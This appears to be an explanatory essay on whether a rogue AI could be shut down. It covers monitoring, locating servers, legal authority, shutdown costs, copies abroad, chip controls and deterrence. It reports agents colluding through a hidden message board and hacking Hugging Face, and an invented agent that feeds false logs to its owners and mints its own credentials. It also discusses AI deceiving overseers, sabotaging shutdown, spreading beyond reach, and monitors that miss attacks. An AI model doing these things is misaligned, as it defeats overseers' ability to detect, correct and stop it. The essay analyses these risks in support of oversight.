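If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, and the chances were independent, all five would hold only about a third of the time. In practice, the conditions affect one another. An obvious emergency would make officials act faster and worry less about the cost. But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, points out that a capable AI system might try to make several safeguards fail together by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown.

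### Noticing in time

OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But before the Hugging Face hack, the company was slow to find out that anything was wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months, leaving one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about. Being able to stop the agents faster would not have helped during those months, because nobody knew of a reason to stop them.

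OpenAI has since changed its monitoring too. According to Axios, an AI system reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to stop them. But the company designed the system after studying that incident, and the next one may look different.

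Anthropic got less reassuring results when it tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring caught 8 attacks every time and missed 20 every time, so it must have caught the other 12 only sometimes. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so these figures don't show how much real misbehaviour the monitoring would miss.

The time available also depends on the kind of harm. A machine takeover that required new factories and power stations would take years, and the obstacles that Kaveh and Hotz describe would give people many chances to notice it. The unplugging argument is much weaker when the damage continues without the AI. Cutting an AI's power would not stop the spread of a program like NotPetya that it had written, or cure people already infected with a pathogen. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum,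 adds that an AI's abilities could grow too quickly for people to recognise the danger in time. It suggests that faster ways of shutting down data centres might be only "a minor palliative".

### Finding the machines

A government that knows where all the large data centres are may still not know which of them, if any, is running the dangerous system. Colgan and colleagues note that the sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that could train it. An electricity company could not pick out a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro drawing 41 kilowatts from the meter of a 100-megawatt data centre.

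Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case without a superintelligence. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts to extract payments from them as "consulting fees". It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The victims might know they were under attack long before anyone knew which rented servers to switch off.

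In a RAND exercise on a similar problem, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that establishing who was responsible was a key need. Investigations take time even when no rogue AI is involved. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, describes a series of outages in November that affected email, air travel and banking. Officials investigated before the Trump administration said the incidents were unconnected.

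Some tools can stop an agent without anyone knowing where it is running. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the passwords and digital keys an agent needs to do its job. This should work well on an agent that uses only the keys its owner gave it. But the agent in the Brown example creates new keys for itself, and nobody has a complete list of them.

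### Who could give the order

The owner of the machines needs nobody's permission to turn them off, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that an owner sometimes will. The difficulty comes when the owner cannot or will not act. Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses on a ladder that ends with the costliest and least precise:

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
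| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It holds credentials that no human knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it, and a court order takes time |
| Force others to cut its network connections | Internet and data-centre companies | There are many connections, and missing one is enough |
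| Cut it off from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses computers abroad |

They conclude that American officials could not legally take the last step quickly, and that if a firm refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. This conclusion applies to moderately dangerous systems. They acknowledge that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation.

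Even an immediate order to the power company might achieve little. Data centres have batteries and generators for power cuts, and many store enough diesel for a day or more. In July 2026, the US government told data centres on the East Coast to generate their own power so that residents could run their air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An order in October similarly allowed large electricity users to be switched to backup power (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). The government can therefore take data centres off the grid in some emergencies, but it expects them to keep working.

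Grid operators worry that data centres disconnect too easily. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, calls for new reliability rules after Virginia's grid lost more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand. A site that runs entirely on its own gas turbines has no grid connection to cut.

Police could still stop a data centre by entering the building and having an engineer shut down the servers and generators. But a telephone call to the power company is not enough, so somebody with the necessary authority and knowledge has to go there or persuade the operator to act.

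Governments can also restrict AI companies by law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market, as The Next Web reported that month. This could stop a company from selling a dangerous model in the EU, but not from running it elsewhere. The US Commerce Department used export controls that summer to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). US officials can evidently act against a leading company under existing law, but blocking customers' access does not turn off the computers running its models. Britain wants a last-resort power to switch off a whole data centre, according to Antipov's Russian report *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ. В крайнем случае выключат целый дата-центр* (2026).

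Two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed a more direct power in July. Their bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to stop their models after certain incidents, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The company would disable or slow down its own software rather than use a physical switch, according to the German broadcaster DW.

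The bill would fill part of the legal gap, but its penalties are small for companies of this size. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $183 million a day, so it could keep defying an order by paying 11% of its revenue. The government could also sue, which would be a stronger but slower threat.

The bill also has gaps in its coverage. It applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, and to models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. At the rental price and chip efficiency used earlier, $100 million would buy a training run of about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26, so the bill might not cover some very capable models unless officials also counted the cost of experiments or used their power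 to change the definition. It would not cover somebody who runs downloaded weights privately. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI could at least argue that the Hugging Face hack, which began in a test, did not count.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Lieu wanted Congress to pass his kill switch bill before newly elected members took their seats. Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won the midterms, though Giella notes that AI is one of the few subjects the parties sometimes agree on.

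### What a shutdown would cost

More than a billion people use AI, and many businesses now depend on it. Accidental outages give some idea of the disruption a deliberate shutdown would cause. On 20 October 2025 a software fault disrupted Amazon's cloud services in northern Virginia for much of a day. Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and the apps of several British banks stopped working for many customers. The affected servers did not lose power, and Amazon's data centres in most other places kept working, as did those of its competitors. An AI system with copies at several companies could have kept running throughout the outage.

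Cutting the power to a whole region would be worse, because it could harm people while barely affecting many of the best-protected computers. When Spain and Portugal lost electricity on 28 April 2025, trains stopped, card payments failed and mobile networks went down as their batteries ran out, but many data centres switched to generators and kept running.

A more precise shutdown would cause less disruption. The Kill Switch Act would have officials consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version. Most customers could probably manage for a week with last month's model. Shutdown is therefore only slightly disruptive when the problem is confined to one new model on its developer's own servers, but very disruptive when officials don't know which systems to stop.

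The more a shutdown would cost, the surer officials also need to be that the danger is real. Suppose a shutdown would cost $5 billion and, if the danger is real, prevent $100 billion of damage. It is worth ordering if the chance of real danger is above 5%. If greater dependence on AI raises the cost of the same shutdown to $50 billion, the chance has to be above 50%. Early warning signs seldom justify that much confidence, so growing dependence on AI would encourage officials to wait.

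The people who order a shutdown may suffer for it too. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* draws a lesson from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board had the legal authority, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The comparison is loose, because the board was removing a popular man and gave the public little explanation. Directors who could point to hacked hospitals would find more support. Still, the episode suggests that people with formal authority over something popular and profitable may soon lose that authority if they use it.

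The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a kill switch can itself be dangerous. Anyone who stole control of a mechanism that could halt services for a billion people could do enormous damage. Companies could require several people to approve a shutdown, but this would slow the response.

### Copies, rivals and worldwide emergencies

If a closed model runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can stop it without anyone else's help. Most use of the leading American models fits this description, and the unplugging argument is strongest there. Nobody can stop Kimi K3.1 Pro this way, because other people have their own copies. If a criminal used it in an attack, police could seize the criminal's computers, but its developer, Moonshot, could not recall the other copies. Most of their owners would be doing nothing wrong and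 would have no reason to stop using the model.

Foreign governments might also refuse to cooperate, and an American order has no force over data centres in their countries. A country that turned off its best AI would give up military and commercial advantages, and it could not be sure that its rivals had turned off theirs. Colgan and colleagues add that if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order, shutting it down is unlikely to work. Setting up elsewhere is harder for an agent that must take a frontier model with it, because the model needs a few dozen specialised chips. It is easier for an agent that calls on a model over the internet, but the model's provider can cut that agent off.

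Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of human extinction, later considered what the United States could do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looked at three extreme measures that the country might take alone and at short notice, and found that none was likely to be reliable:

- Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground. But their effect on equipment inside buildings is very uncertain, they could wreck the power grids that people need, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack.
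- Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread. The network has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is probably impossible, and even a partial one would disrupt essential services without destroying the AI.
- Specialised AI programs could hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. Nobody has shown that this would work, and the programs might themselves get out of control.

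Vermeer chose not to analyse cutting the power to particular data centres, which he thought would probably work better where authorities could identify the targets. His findings therefore don't count against unplugging a system that is still in one place. Because they show that a system is much harder to stop after it has spread, he recommends that countries plan together in advance and concentrate on preventing such an emergency.

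### Limits that people impose on purpose

Governments can also restrict the supply of chips before anything goes wrong. Export controls slow only the buyers a government chooses, and they work only while officials enforce them and smugglers fail to get round them. A shortage of electrical transformers, by contrast, slows everyone building data centres until factories catch up, and needs no enforcement.

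Chips suit this kind of control because few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. A government with influence over these firms can affect the supply of AI hardware almost everywhere.

On 19 November 2026, the United States extended its controls to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

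If that estimate is right, a deliberate limit can hold back a leading developer more than waiting for a grid connection has. But the United States had been restricting chip sales to China since 2022, and buyers adapted by turning to overseas data centres. The rule also doesn't affect models that Chinese companies have already released, or American companies, which have the most capable models.

Some proposals would build the control into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested chips that would stop running unless somebody renewed their licence, Axios reports. Authorities could then stop a machine without finding it or visiting the building, which would address several weaknesses in the unplugging argument. However, designers would have to make the mechanism much harder to bypass than existing versions, and all the countries with access to advanced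 chips would have to agree to use it. It would also not cover the chips already in use, most of which will take several years to wear out.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on threats instead of licences. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI company Scale AI. They argue that a state that built a superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control and endanger them if it lost control, so rivals would have a reason to sabotage the project either way. Since every state can foresee this, none should expect to finish such a project undisturbed. They call the resulting stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists.

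The threat is believable because data centres are vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues describe possible actions that escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres or power stations. Building a data centre deep underground would offer some protection from missiles, but it could take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal employees could still do damage. Attacks like these could force a state to stop without its agreement, which is one answer to the worry that rivals will not cooperate.

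Deterrence of this kind works only against projects that rivals can detect. Better algorithms let developers do more with smaller sites, and a foreign government may struggle to distinguish a dangerous training run from an ordinary commercial one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to help detect such projects. An attack after training has finished might destroy the building but miss a copy of the weights, and an attack based on a mistake could start a war. To reduce that danger, they recommend building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses.

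They do not expect such threats to restrain terrorists, and propose tracking AI chips and guarding model weights to keep terrorists from getting either. The containment argument's central fact is that powerful AI depends on large, fragile machinery. Under their plan, that fact is useful only to governments that watch the machinery closely and can credibly threaten to attack it.
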